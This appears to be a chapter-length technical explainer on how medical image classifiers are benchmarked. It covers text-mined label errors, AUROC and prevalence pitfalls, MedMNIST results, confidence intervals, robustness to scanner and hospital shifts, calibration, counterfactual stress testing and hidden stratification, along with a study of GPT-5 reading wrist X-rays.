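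Retinal datasets show how much the number of graders per image can matter. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on images that had each been graded by several ophthalmologists. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on two test sets. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to reproduce the result with public images that had one grade each. They got 0.951 on EyePACS and 0.853 on Messidor-2, an extended version of Messidor. The training images and some details of the method also differed, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

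Comparisons with doctors also need care, because the results depend on the conditions the doctors work under. On Camelyon16, a system must decide whether a lymph node slide contains breast cancer cells. Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues (2017) compared the competition's algorithms with eleven pathologists, who had about two hours for 129 slides. The best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.994, and the pathologists averaged 0.810. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, reached 0.966. Much of the algorithm's lead may have come from the time limit. A successor dataset, Camelyon17, added slides from more hospitals.

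### How often are text-mined labels wrong?

Text-mined labels can be wrong because the software misreads the report. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) compared labelling programs with radiologists who read the same reports, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 if both are perfect. CheXpert's original program scored 0.743 and their neural network scored 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805.

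The other source of error is that a report doesn't fully describe the image, and better software can't correct this. A radiologist who is asked about a feeding tube may not mention an old scar, and one who knows the patient's history may report pneumonia on faint evidence. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) found substantial disagreement between the labels radiologists gave to reports and the labels radiologists gave to the matching images.

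Oakden-Rayner (2020), a radiologist, measured the combined label error by looking at about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and MURA. In ChestX-ray14, the precision of the labels was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation claimed. The labels in MURA, which only distinguish normal from abnormal, were more accurate overall, but for worn, arthritic joints their sensitivity was 60% and their specificity was 82%. These figures come from one reader and a small sample, so they show that the problem is serious but not its exact size.

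Errors of this size distort test results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and that text mining labels 60 as positive, 42 of them correctly. Measured against those labels, a classifier that identified exactly the 50 true cases would have 42 hits, eight false alarms and 18 misses, for a sensitivity of 70%. A classifier that had learned to reproduce the labelling errors would score 100%. This could happen because developers usually train on labels from the same software.

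Datasets with text-mined labels are still useful for training, since a network can learn a good deal from many imperfect labels. For testing, a few hundred images labelled by a panel or from CT scans are better evidence than 100,000 with text-mined labels, because adding images doesn't remove a systematic error in the labels.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a failure

AUROC depends only on the order of a classifier's scores. Suppose three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds two of the three ill patients.

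If a hospital processes its images differently and every score halves, the order stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.45, and at the same threshold the classifier flags no one. The hospital could fix this by choosing a new threshold if it noticed the problem and had enough local cases with known diagnoses.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that no clinic would use. One classifier might rank 80% of ill patients above every healthy patient and spread the other 20% evenly among the healthy. A second might mix all the ill patients evenly with the highest-scoring fifth of the healthy. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If a clinic accepts false alarms in at most 5% of healthy patients, the first classifier detects 81% of the ill and the second detects 25%.

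A developer who has chosen an operating point should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at that point, measured on data not used to choose it. AUROC remains useful before the developer has decided how to trade misses against false alarms.

### The share of patients who are ill

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. For sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p,

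precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The table applies a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients.

| | Half are ill | One in 100 is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but in the second a doctor must check twelve alarms to find one ill patient. That may be acceptable if the check is a second look at the image, but much less so if it is a biopsy. Negative results become more reliable as the disease gets rarer. In the second column, only one of the 892 patients without an alarm is ill.

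Medical image datasets often contain a higher proportion of disease cases than a clinic would see. Of the 129 test slides in Camelyon16, 49 contain cancer. In the 2020 ISIC competition, melanomas made up 1.8% of the training images, which is closer to the rate in screening. If a paper reports sensitivity and specificity, anyone can recalculate precision for a particular clinic's disease rate. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as in the test set, which may not be true. Advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, so a test set full of severe cases will overstate sensitivity in a screening programme.

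### MedMNIST and the value of bigger models

MedMNIST puts twelve existing collections into one standard format, so that researchers can test a method on many tasks at once. The collections range from 780 breast ultrasound images to 236,386 images of kidney cells. They include ChestX-ray14 and HAM10000, along with their labels. MedMNIST's images were originally only 28 pixels wide. A later version, MedMNIST+, adds widths of 64, 128 and 224 pixels, and MedMNIST-C adds artificial image faults.

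*Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten networks. Some were convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and others were vision transformers, a newer design that relates every part of the image to every other. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of four of the networks over the twelve collections after full training.

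| | 28 pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 80.3 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.2 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| DINO (transformer) | 78.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

Larger networks did not do better. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million adjustable parameters, compared with 138 million for VGG16 and 86 million for ViT-B/16. Accuracy also improved little when image size increased beyond 128 pixels. Doerrich and colleagues conclude that developers can try out ideas on small images, which saves computing time.

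This advice suits early development better than safety testing. If a chest X-ray covers 35 cm, one pixel is 12.5 mm wide at the lowest resolution and 1.6 mm at the highest. The edge of a collapsed lung appears as a line thinner than a pixel at either resolution. The average score over twelve tasks can stop improving as resolution rises, even if the few patients with small or faint signs would benefit from more detail.

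Foundation models gave mixed results. DINO had learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs. When Doerrich and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only a final layer on the medical images, it reached 85.1%, slightly more than after full training. SAM, a model trained to outline objects, reached only 61.2% with the same method.

The ranking of network designs depends on how they are trained. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (Wu and Papież, 2025) tested twelve networks, including eight from the earlier study, but adjusted the size of the training steps for each type of network. Transformers then performed best on most tasks. On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 rose from 83.8% in the earlier study to 91.7%. A claim that one design suits medical images better therefore needs to hold under more than one way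 of training.

Wu and Papież also cite results for three models that other researchers had trained on medical data. On skin lesions, these models scored between 71.9% and 86.6%, while the general-purpose DINOv2 scored 92.0%. But the medical models were trained with yet another recipe, so the comparison is weak evidence against medical pre-training.

The skin dataset HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of only 7,470 lesions. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2025) found that MedMNIST's version was split by photograph rather than by lesion, so some lesions appear in both the training and the test images. A network can score well on these by recognising lesions it saw in training.

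One of Wu and Papież's results shows how misleading accuracy can be. With only a final layer trained, SAM classified exactly 66.88% of the skin photographs correctly at every image size and in every repetition. Its AUROC was 51%, no better than guessing. About 67% of the photographs in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so SAM had almost certainly labelled every lesion a mole, including every melanoma.

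### When is one classifier better than another?

*Metrics Reloaded* (2024) is a guide to avoiding such mistakes. Maier-Hein, Reinke and more than 70 other specialists agreed on its contents over several rounds of surveys. Researchers first describe their problem in a standard form, giving details such as how rare each class is, whether some errors are worse than others and whether doctors will see a probability or a yes-or-no answer. For a classifier, the guide then usually recommends one score at the chosen threshold and one across all thresholds. If anyone will rely on the stated probabilities, it usually also recommends checking that, for example, outcomes given a 20% probability occur about 20% of the time.

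Even a well-chosen score has a margin of error. For an accuracy a on n test images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

MedMNIST's breast ultrasound test set has 156 images. Wu and Papież measured an accuracy of 91.7% on it for ViT-B/16 and 91.2% for DenseNet-121, a difference of less than one image. With 156 images, the 95% margin of error at 91.7% is 4.3 percentage points either way. They also report a spread of about half a point for each network, but this only reflects how much the result changed when they repeated the training, not how much it would change with different patients.

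Few researchers report the margin of error. In *Confidence Intervals Uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half of the papers didn't assess variability at all, and only one gave a confidence interval. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing intervals from the published averages. The typical interval was three times as wide as the typical gap between the best method and the runner-up, and in more than 60% of papers the runner-up's score fell inside the best method's interval.

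Two methods are usually tested on the same images, so if they fail on mostly the same patients, a small difference between them can be real even when their intervals overlap. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), by many of the same researchers, allowed for this by estimating how often two methods agree. More than 80% of the papers in the sample claimed that a new method outperformed older ones. In 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, the probability that the claim was false exceeded 5%. The published results in those papers were too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard, though the claims could still be true.

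### A test of GPT-5 on wrist X-rays

A study in the journal *Emergency Radiology* in October 2026 shows how many choices lie behind a single figure. According to Arab 48, the researchers gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 396 front-view wrist X-rays from MURA. They asked in a separate conversation for each whether it showed a fracture, yes or no. The fractures in question were of the distal radius, the end of the forearm bone next to the wrist. After excluding 26 images on which the answer was unclear, they had these results:

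| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answered yes | 87 | 59 |
| GPT-5 answered no | 83 | 141 |
| Total | 170 | 200 |

GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 51.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 59%) and a specificity of 70.5%. This is somewhat better than guessing, but no hospital could rely on it to rule out a fracture.

Two orthopaedic surgeons agreed on a new label for each image, and these labels replaced MURA's own as the reference standard. The new labels were needed because "abnormal" in MURA covers more than fractures. Under the old labels, a correct answer of "no fracture" for an arthritic wrist would have counted as a miss. The new labels are still opinions, and CT scans might have revealed fractures that the surgeons overlooked.

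Leaving out the unclear answers probably overstated the model's accuracy. If they count as errors, accuracy falls from 61.6% to 57.6%. If all 26 images with unclear answers showed fractures, GPT-5 identified only 87 of 196 fracture images, or 44%. But an unclear answer does less harm than a confident wrong one, since it may prompt a doctor to look more closely.

RadLE 2.0, a benchmark of 200 radiology cases from Ashoka University in India, gives full points for a confident correct diagnosis, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro would have ranked first among the models on plain accuracy.

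GPT-5 also had less information than a doctor, who would know where the wrist hurt and would normally have a side view too. The missing side view may not explain most of the misses, because BoneView, a product built to find fractures, had a sensitivity of 92.0% and a specificity of 98.5% on front-view wrist X-rays, according to Consultant360. BoneView was tested on different patients with a different reference standard, so the gap between the two systems is approximate.

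In a test where nearly half of the images showed a fracture, 60% of GPT-5's positive answers were right. That share would fall to about 30% if one patient in five had a fracture. A study can avoid this recalculation by including every eligible patient in turn. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes such a study, which included 500 consecutive patients with suspected fractures at each hospital.

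GPT-5 may have trained on some of MURA's public X-rays, a possibility that also applies to the web photographs in driving benchmarks. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, which compared three older general-purpose models with a purpose-trained network on images of children's wrists, acknowledges the same uncertainty. Earlier exposure would tend to raise a score, so it can't explain a poor one.

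OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, and the result is little evidence of how those perform. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (2026), ChatGPT 5.3 found 72.0% of distal radius fractures, Claude Opus 4.6 found 93.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 99.6% and Grok 4.1 found 39.6%. Without the matching specificities, these figures can't show which model is best. The same model can also give different answers to the same images. Over repeated runs, the sensitivity of ERNIE 5.0 ranged from 30% to 74%, so a single run could have put it far below ChatGPT 5.3's average or slightly above it.

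## Do medical benchmarks reproduce changes of scanner, hospital and image quality?

A classifier that works well at the hospital that supplied its training images may do worse at another with different machines and patients. Researchers test for this by degrading images artificially or by collecting images from a second hospital. A newer method uses a generative model to redraw an X-ray as another scanner would have recorded it.

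### What changes between hospitals

*BenchMD* (Wantlin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines 19 public medical datasets and lists how they differ. One set of mammograms contains digital images from Vietnamese hospitals, dating from 2018 to 2020, while another contains scanned films from US hospitals, dating from 1988 to 1999. The average tube current was 222 milliamperes for a US collection of lung CT scans, compared with 162 for a Portuguese collection. A lower current exposes the patient to less radiation but makes the image noisier. Skin photographs from Spain were taken with dermatoscopes, which are lighted magnifiers, while Brazilian hospitals used smartphones.

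Pathology laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make the cells visible, and the colours vary with the dyes and the slide scanner. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, can then remove fine detail from the stored image.

Labelling also differs between datasets. A Japanese retinal dataset merges two of the five usual grades of diabetic retinopathy. In BenchMD's skin task, the category "other diseases" includes benign keratosis-like growths in HAM10000 but not in the Spanish dataset. A classifier can therefore score lower at a second hospital because staff there sort the same findings differently.

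### Different images or more disease?

A new hospital may also have a different share of ill patients. If ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The probabilities it reports become wrong, but a simple formula corrects them:

new odds = reported odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in the training data)

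The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). Suppose that 20% of the training patients had pneumonia (odds of 0.25) and that the classifier gives an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia (odds of 1). At a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, the odds are 0.0204. The corrected odds for the X-ray are 1 × 0.0204/0.25 = 0.082, or a probability of 7.5%.

No such formula exists for a new scanner, because images that look different can alter sensitivity and specificity themselves. To measure a scanner's effect, researchers have to keep the disease rate the same in both sets of images. Otherwise they may blame the scanner for a loss of precision that comes from a lower disease rate. In practice, the scanner and the disease rate often change together. A specialist hospital may have a newer scanner and sicker patients, whose disease is easier to see.

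### Faults chosen for each kind of image

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, applied artificial faults to the test images of the twelve MedMNIST+ collections, which cover nine imaging methods. They chose faults that occur with each method, such as air bubbles and stain deposits on microscope slides, speckle noise in ultrasound images, and black corners and printed characters in dermatoscope photographs. Each fault has five severity levels.

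They trained five networks on clean images and tested them on clean and corrupted ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each class so that a common diagnosis can't dominate the result.

| | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 points |
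| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 points |

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was 1.6 points worse than VGG16 on clean images but 6.1 points better on corrupted ones, so a developer who looked only at the clean results would choose VGG16. ViT-B/16's advantage was largest for noise, where it made about half as many errors as AlexNet.

Di Salvo and colleagues also report a relative error, which compares each network's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's. VGG16's average drop was smaller than AlexNet's, but its relative error is 114, which suggests a larger drop. This happens because the measure divides VGG16's drop by AlexNet's for each fault before averaging the ratios. If a fault lowers AlexNet's accuracy by one point and VGG16's by three, the ratio is 300%, even though neither network lost much. The plain drop in accuracy is easier to interpret.

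The group then added the same faults to the training images of another network, ResNet-18. Its AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points on average. When they tested it only on categories of fault left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, almost the same as the 3.9 points from a standard method not designed for medical images. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on anticipating the kinds of fault in the test images.

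### Models that match images with text

Vision-language models learn from pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, the model compares it with short descriptions of the possible diagnoses and picks the closest match, so a hospital can use the model without training it for the task. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million everyday images, and BioMedCLIP from 15 million images in medical articles.

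In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) tested these and other models on a new benchmark, MediMeta-C. It applies seven faults, including blur, noise and altered brightness, at five severities to five kinds of medical image. They also built RobustMedCLIP by fine-tuning BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images of each kind.

The table gives each model's errors as a percentage of CLIP's errors on the same images. A value below 100 is better than CLIP.

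| | BioMedCLIP, clean | BioMedCLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 111.2 | 112.4 | 24.3 | 70.1 |
| Mammograms | 90.1 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 100.0 | 98.4 | 62.6 | 78.0 |
| Retinal photographs | 364.0 | 372.3 | 95.0 | 134.1 |
| Retinal cross-sections | 104.8 | 103.7 | 42.7 | 69.0 |

Medical training data alone didn't make BioMedCLIP more reliable than CLIP on most of these tasks. BioMedCLIP already made 3.6 times as many errors as CLIP on clean retinal photographs, so its result of 372 on the corrupted ones reflects poor performance on the task itself rather than extreme fragility.

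RobustMedCLIP did better than CLIP on four of the five kinds of corrupted image, but in all four its lead was smaller than on clean images. On blood cells, it made about a quarter as many errors as CLIP when the images were clean, but 98.7% as many when they had impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white ones. It had also been trained on images from these datasets, and most of its competitors had not. Much of the improvement that Imam and colleagues describe as robustness is therefore better accuracy on the task. Hospitals still benefit from fewer errors on corrupted images, whatever the cause.

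### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks may be fragile because they rely on details that mean nothing to a doctor. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature nonrobust if it helps predict the diagnosis, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels makes it indicate a different diagnosis.

To find out whether medical images contain such features, they trained a network on each of five MedMNIST collections, then altered the training images until the network assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. They labelled each altered image with that wrong class. No pixel changed by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels, so to a specialist the new training set would look like the original images with random labels. They then trained a second network on this set.

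The second network still did better than guessing on unaltered test images with their correct labels. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% for bowel tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% for pneumonia on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Since the visible content of the training images didn't match their labels, the network must have learned from the patterns that people can't see.

A separate experiment used adversarial training, which penalises a network if the most damaging small change to an image's pixels changes its answer. This discourages reliance on nonrobust features. The table compares it with ordinary training, using the faults from MedMNIST-C.

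| | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 88.6% | 24.9% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal cross-sections | 82.9% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On corrupted images, the ordinary network was barely better than guessing among the retinal task's four classes. Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in most collections, but not for pneumonia.

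Mouton and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on where a hospital will use the network. If the images will always come from the same well-maintained scanner, the loss of ordinary accuracy may not be worth it. Their figures probably overstate the trade-off for current products, because they used images only 32 pixels wide and networks with no earlier training. They also didn't add the faults to the training images, which might have narrowed the gap with less loss of ordinary accuracy. The networks in MedMNIST-C, which had already been trained on everyday photographs and used images 224 pixels wide, lost far less accuracy on average.

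### Tests at a second hospital

As with artificial fog in driving, success on artificial faults doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well after natural changes, such as a move to a second hospital. Camelyon17-wilds, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), instead uses real differences between hospitals. It contains small patches of lymph node slides from five hospitals, and a network must decide whether a patch shows breast cancer cells. The network is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another.

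*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from only 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides from the unfamiliar hospital. Patches from one slide show the same patient's tissue with the same stain, so ten slides contain much less information than the number of patches suggests and can't represent the variety of a hospital's patients.

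For comparison, researchers also test the network on 33,560 patches from the familiar hospitals. These come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the network has already seen tissue from those patients. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects new patients as well as a new hospital, and probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. Each set contains equal numbers of patches with and without tumour tissue, so the proportion of tumour patches can't explain a gap between the scores.

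BenchMD covers more kinds of data, including heart and brain recordings as well as images. Wantlin and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and tested them, without further training, on datasets from other hospitals. They compared five ways of preparing a network. Some first train it to pick up general patterns from unlabelled medical data or everyday photographs, and one skips this step.

The method that did best in tests at the home hospital was sometimes not the best elsewhere. On lung CT scans, a method called e-Mix was the best in most home tests and the worst in every test at the second hospital. On skin images, networks without any preparation were nearly perfect on the home data once they had enough labelled examples, but they were never the best on data from elsewhere. On mammograms, the same method was best on both datasets when trained with all the labelled data.

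BenchMD can't show why a method fails, because several things change at once between its datasets. The two mammogram datasets, for example, differ in country, decade, recording technology and labelling. A developer who finds a drop in performance would need further tests to know whether to collect images from newer scanners or to correct the labels.

Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, trained two network designs on each of four public ultrasound datasets to separate benign from malignant lesions. Mean AUROC fell from 0.801 on new patients from the same dataset to 0.719 on the other datasets. Unlike Camelyon17-wilds, Wang kept all of a patient's images in either the training or the test set, so patients seen in training didn't inflate the 0.801.

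Cropping the images to the lesion helped, especially for the vision transformer, whose AUROC on other datasets rose from 0.666 to 0.805. Cropping removes much of the surrounding image, which may differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to cancer. However, Wang took the position of each lesion from the datasets' annotations. In a clinic, a doctor or another program would have to find the lesion first and might miss it.

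### Hospitals that change over time

*FedMedICL* (Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues) simulates hospitals whose patients change while a classifier is still learning. It uses federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends only the network's parameters, not the images, to a central program. The program averages the parameters from all the hospitals and returns the result.

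FedMedICL divides each of six datasets among simulated hospitals, usually ten, and gives some hospitals far more patients from one group, such as older people. The mix of patients then changes over four stages. The benchmark combines unequal numbers of each diagnosis, different patient groups and changes over time, which earlier benchmarks tested separately.

One of the simplest methods did best on five of the six datasets. It balances the training batches so that rare diagnoses appear as often as common ones. More elaborate methods that had done well in benchmarks with a single kind of change did worse here. One of them needs many rounds of training to converge, which it doesn't get if the patients keep changing.

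In another simulation, COVID-19 reaches five hospitals at different speeds. In three hospitals, the share of patients with COVID-19 is 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% over four stages. In the other two, it is 0%, 0%, 10% and 50%. Methods that quickly learned to recognise COVID-19 became worse at recognising other conditions. A method that kept replaying older examples retained its performance on earlier conditions but was slow to learn the new disease. A hospital that updates its software during an outbreak should therefore retest it on the diseases it already detected well.

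The simulated hospitals differ less than real ones would. Alhamoud and colleagues created them by splitting datasets, so hospitals in the same simulation share image sources. The COVID-19 images are an exception. They came from a separate collection, so a network might learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease.

### When the stated probability is wrong

Doctors may rely on a classifier's confidence as well as its answer. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

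The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts images into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose that a classifier is 95% confident about 60 images and right about 54 of them, which is 90%. It is 70% confident about 40 other images and right about 24, which is 60%. The error is

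0.6 × (0.95 − 0.90) + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A low value doesn't make a classifier useful. If 10% of patients are ill and the classifier gives every patient a 10% probability of illness, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone apart.

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, and temperature scaling divides these scores by a constant T. For a yes-or-no question, a difference of 3 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 95%. With T = 2, the difference becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls to 82%, but the answer stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled images that they kept out of training, usually from their own hospital, so T may be wrong for images from another hospital.

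In Wang's ultrasound study, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error on other datasets from 0.180 to 0.150. Most of the error remained.

The largest study of this problem, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), compares 420 networks on eight tasks, four of them medical. The medical tasks change the scanner for mammograms, the cameras and countries for retinal photographs, the hospital for chest X-rays, and the stain for lymph node slides. The disease rate also changes in the retinal and chest X-ray tasks, which can worsen calibration even if the images look the same.

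Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single networks after a change of hospital or equipment by adding photographs of surface textures, which have nothing to do with medicine, to the images they used to choose T. A texture set about a tenth as large as the set of ordinary images was enough. One plausible explanation is that networks are too confident about such meaningless images, so including them leads to a T that lowers confidence more. The lower confidence often made calibration worse at the original hospital, including on the chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph node slides. A method designed for changes of hospital or equipment did no better than temperature scaling once both used the texture photographs.

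Averaging the predictions of three networks also improved calibration. With averaging, the texture photographs often made calibration worse, and calibrating each network normally beforehand worked better. Networks that started from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both on data from the same source as their training data and on data from other sources. A hospital that wants reliable probabilities still has to check them on its own patients, because none of these methods measures the remaining error.

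### Redrawing an X-ray for another scanner

Collecting labelled images from every scanner is expensive, and a rare disease may yield too few cases. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, propose to generate them from existing images. Their method works as follows:

1. A generative model learns from images labelled with the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. It needs no diagnoses.
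2. For a test image, the model computes a set of numbers that describe what the scanner and sex do not account for, above all the patient's anatomy.
3. The researchers change one entry, such as the scanner type, and the model redraws the image from the same numbers.
4. The classifier judges the redrawn images, and the researchers compare its score with the score on the originals.

The model is causal in the sense that the researchers specify what influences what. They assume that the scanner and the patient's sex each affect the image but not each other.

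To check the method, they trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real images from the other make and on images redrawn to imitate it. They selected the real images so that the pneumonia rate and the patients' ages matched those for the scanner used in training. They also trained classifiers on one sex and tested them on the other, and trained breast density classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on three others. For comparison, they ran simple stress tests that changed the brightness, contrast, gamma or sharpness of the original images, or blurred them.

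The table shows how well each kind of test predicted the change in score on real images.

| | Redrawn images: right direction | Redrawn images: correlation | Best simple test: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex together | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammography scanner | 96% | 0.69 | Lower |

On Philips images, the real scores fell substantially. Estimates of the change in average precision from the redrawn images were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple tests, which underestimated the fall. On IDC images, the real scores rose, and so did the scores on the redrawn images. Testing only brightness and contrast would have missed both changes.

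The high correlation for X-ray scanners is weaker evidence than it seems because it combines 18 results, nine for each scanner. If every score fell on Philips and rose on IDC, a test that predicted those two directions would produce a high correlation even if it could not distinguish which classifier coped better with a given scanner. Kendall's τ measures how consistently the test and the real images put pairs of results in the same order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the test got the directions right but ordered the results randomly within each scanner, τ would be about 0.53, and the measured value was 0.49. The redrawn images thus predicted whether a new scanner would raise or lower scores, but there is little sign that they could identify the best classifier for it. τ was higher for recorded sex (0.70) and for sex and scanner together (0.83).

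The advantage of redrawn images over simple tests also varied. For one mammography scanner, the Lorad Selenia, the simple tests had slightly smaller errors than the redrawn images. For another, the Senograph 2000D, the redrawn images underestimated the drop almost as badly as the simple tests did. The researchers used only one strength of each simple test, and the tests might have done better at other strengths. Some real test sets were also small. The Philips set contained 121 cases of pneumonia, and one set for a combined change contained 54.

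The main objection is that the generative model might remove a faint sign of pneumonia while changing the scanner, or add something that resembles one. The classifier's score would then change for a reason unrelated to the real scanner. The model wasn't trained on which details matter for the diagnosis, and Stammel and colleagues leave having radiologists review the images to future work. They also point out that changing the recorded sex can alter other things that differ between men and women in the data, such as how staff took the X-ray. A drop in performance on that test therefore doesn't prove that anatomy is the cause.

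The comparison with real images answers part of this objection for the scanners in the study, but a hospital would want to use the method where no such check is possible. The model also has to learn from images from the new scanner, though these don't need diagnoses. The method could therefore help a hospital that has owned a scanner for a few months and has few confirmed cases, but it can't predict the effect of a scanner that hasn't produced any images yet.

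### Valid photographs that cause errors

Out-of-distribution detection may not help when an image differs from the training data in an ordinary way. In teledermatology, patients or local clinics photograph the skin and send the pictures to a specialist, so light, distance and angle vary. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a photograph can get a normal outlier score because it is a valid picture of skin, and that the network may still misclassify it with apparent confidence. In driving, the method of Schmidt and colleagues recognised bad weather almost perfectly, but fog changes an image much more than an unusual camera angle does.

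Gröger and colleagues tested nine networks on six skin datasets with several photographs of each patient or lesion. On average, the networks gave two photographs of the same case different diagnoses half of the time. For cases with both correct and incorrect answers, the researchers then tested whether any score could pick out a photograph that the network classified correctly. One score, based on how typical the size of the network's internal features was, did no better than chance. The network's own confidence did somewhat better, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70.

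These results support the argument only indirectly, because the researchers compared photographs of the same case and did not measure how often an out-of-distribution detector would have raised an alarm.

If someone who knew the diagnosis always picked a correctly classified photograph where one existed, the F1 score would rise by 19.6 percentage points over a random choice. The best automatic selection gained 4.4 points. The larger figure overstates what a better selection method could achieve, because it also counts lucky guesses. A network that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would be right on at least one of three photographs in 87.5% of cases. Clinics don't have to choose a single photograph, and averaging the network's probabilities over all the photographs of a case also gained 4.4 points.

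## Do medical benchmarks reveal missed rare diseases, weak subgroups and shortcuts?

A classifier can do well in tests at several hospitals and still miss most cases of a dangerous disease, because few patients in any of the tests have it. It can also reach correct answers using features unrelated to the disease. Neither problem is visible in an overall score, and most datasets lack the labels needed to detect either one.

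### Hidden stratification

Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients with the disease a classifier should detect. Of these, 950 have a common form, and the classifier detects 940 of them. The other 50 have a rare form that needs urgent treatment, and the classifier detects 10 of them. Overall sensitivity is 950/1,000, or 95%, but sensitivity for the rare form is 10/50, or 20%. If the classifier missed all 50 rare cases, overall sensitivity would still be 94%.

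Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class such as "lung cancer" contains several kinds of tumour that look different, but the dataset has one label for all of them. Serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones, so poor performance in a small group may do disproportionate harm.

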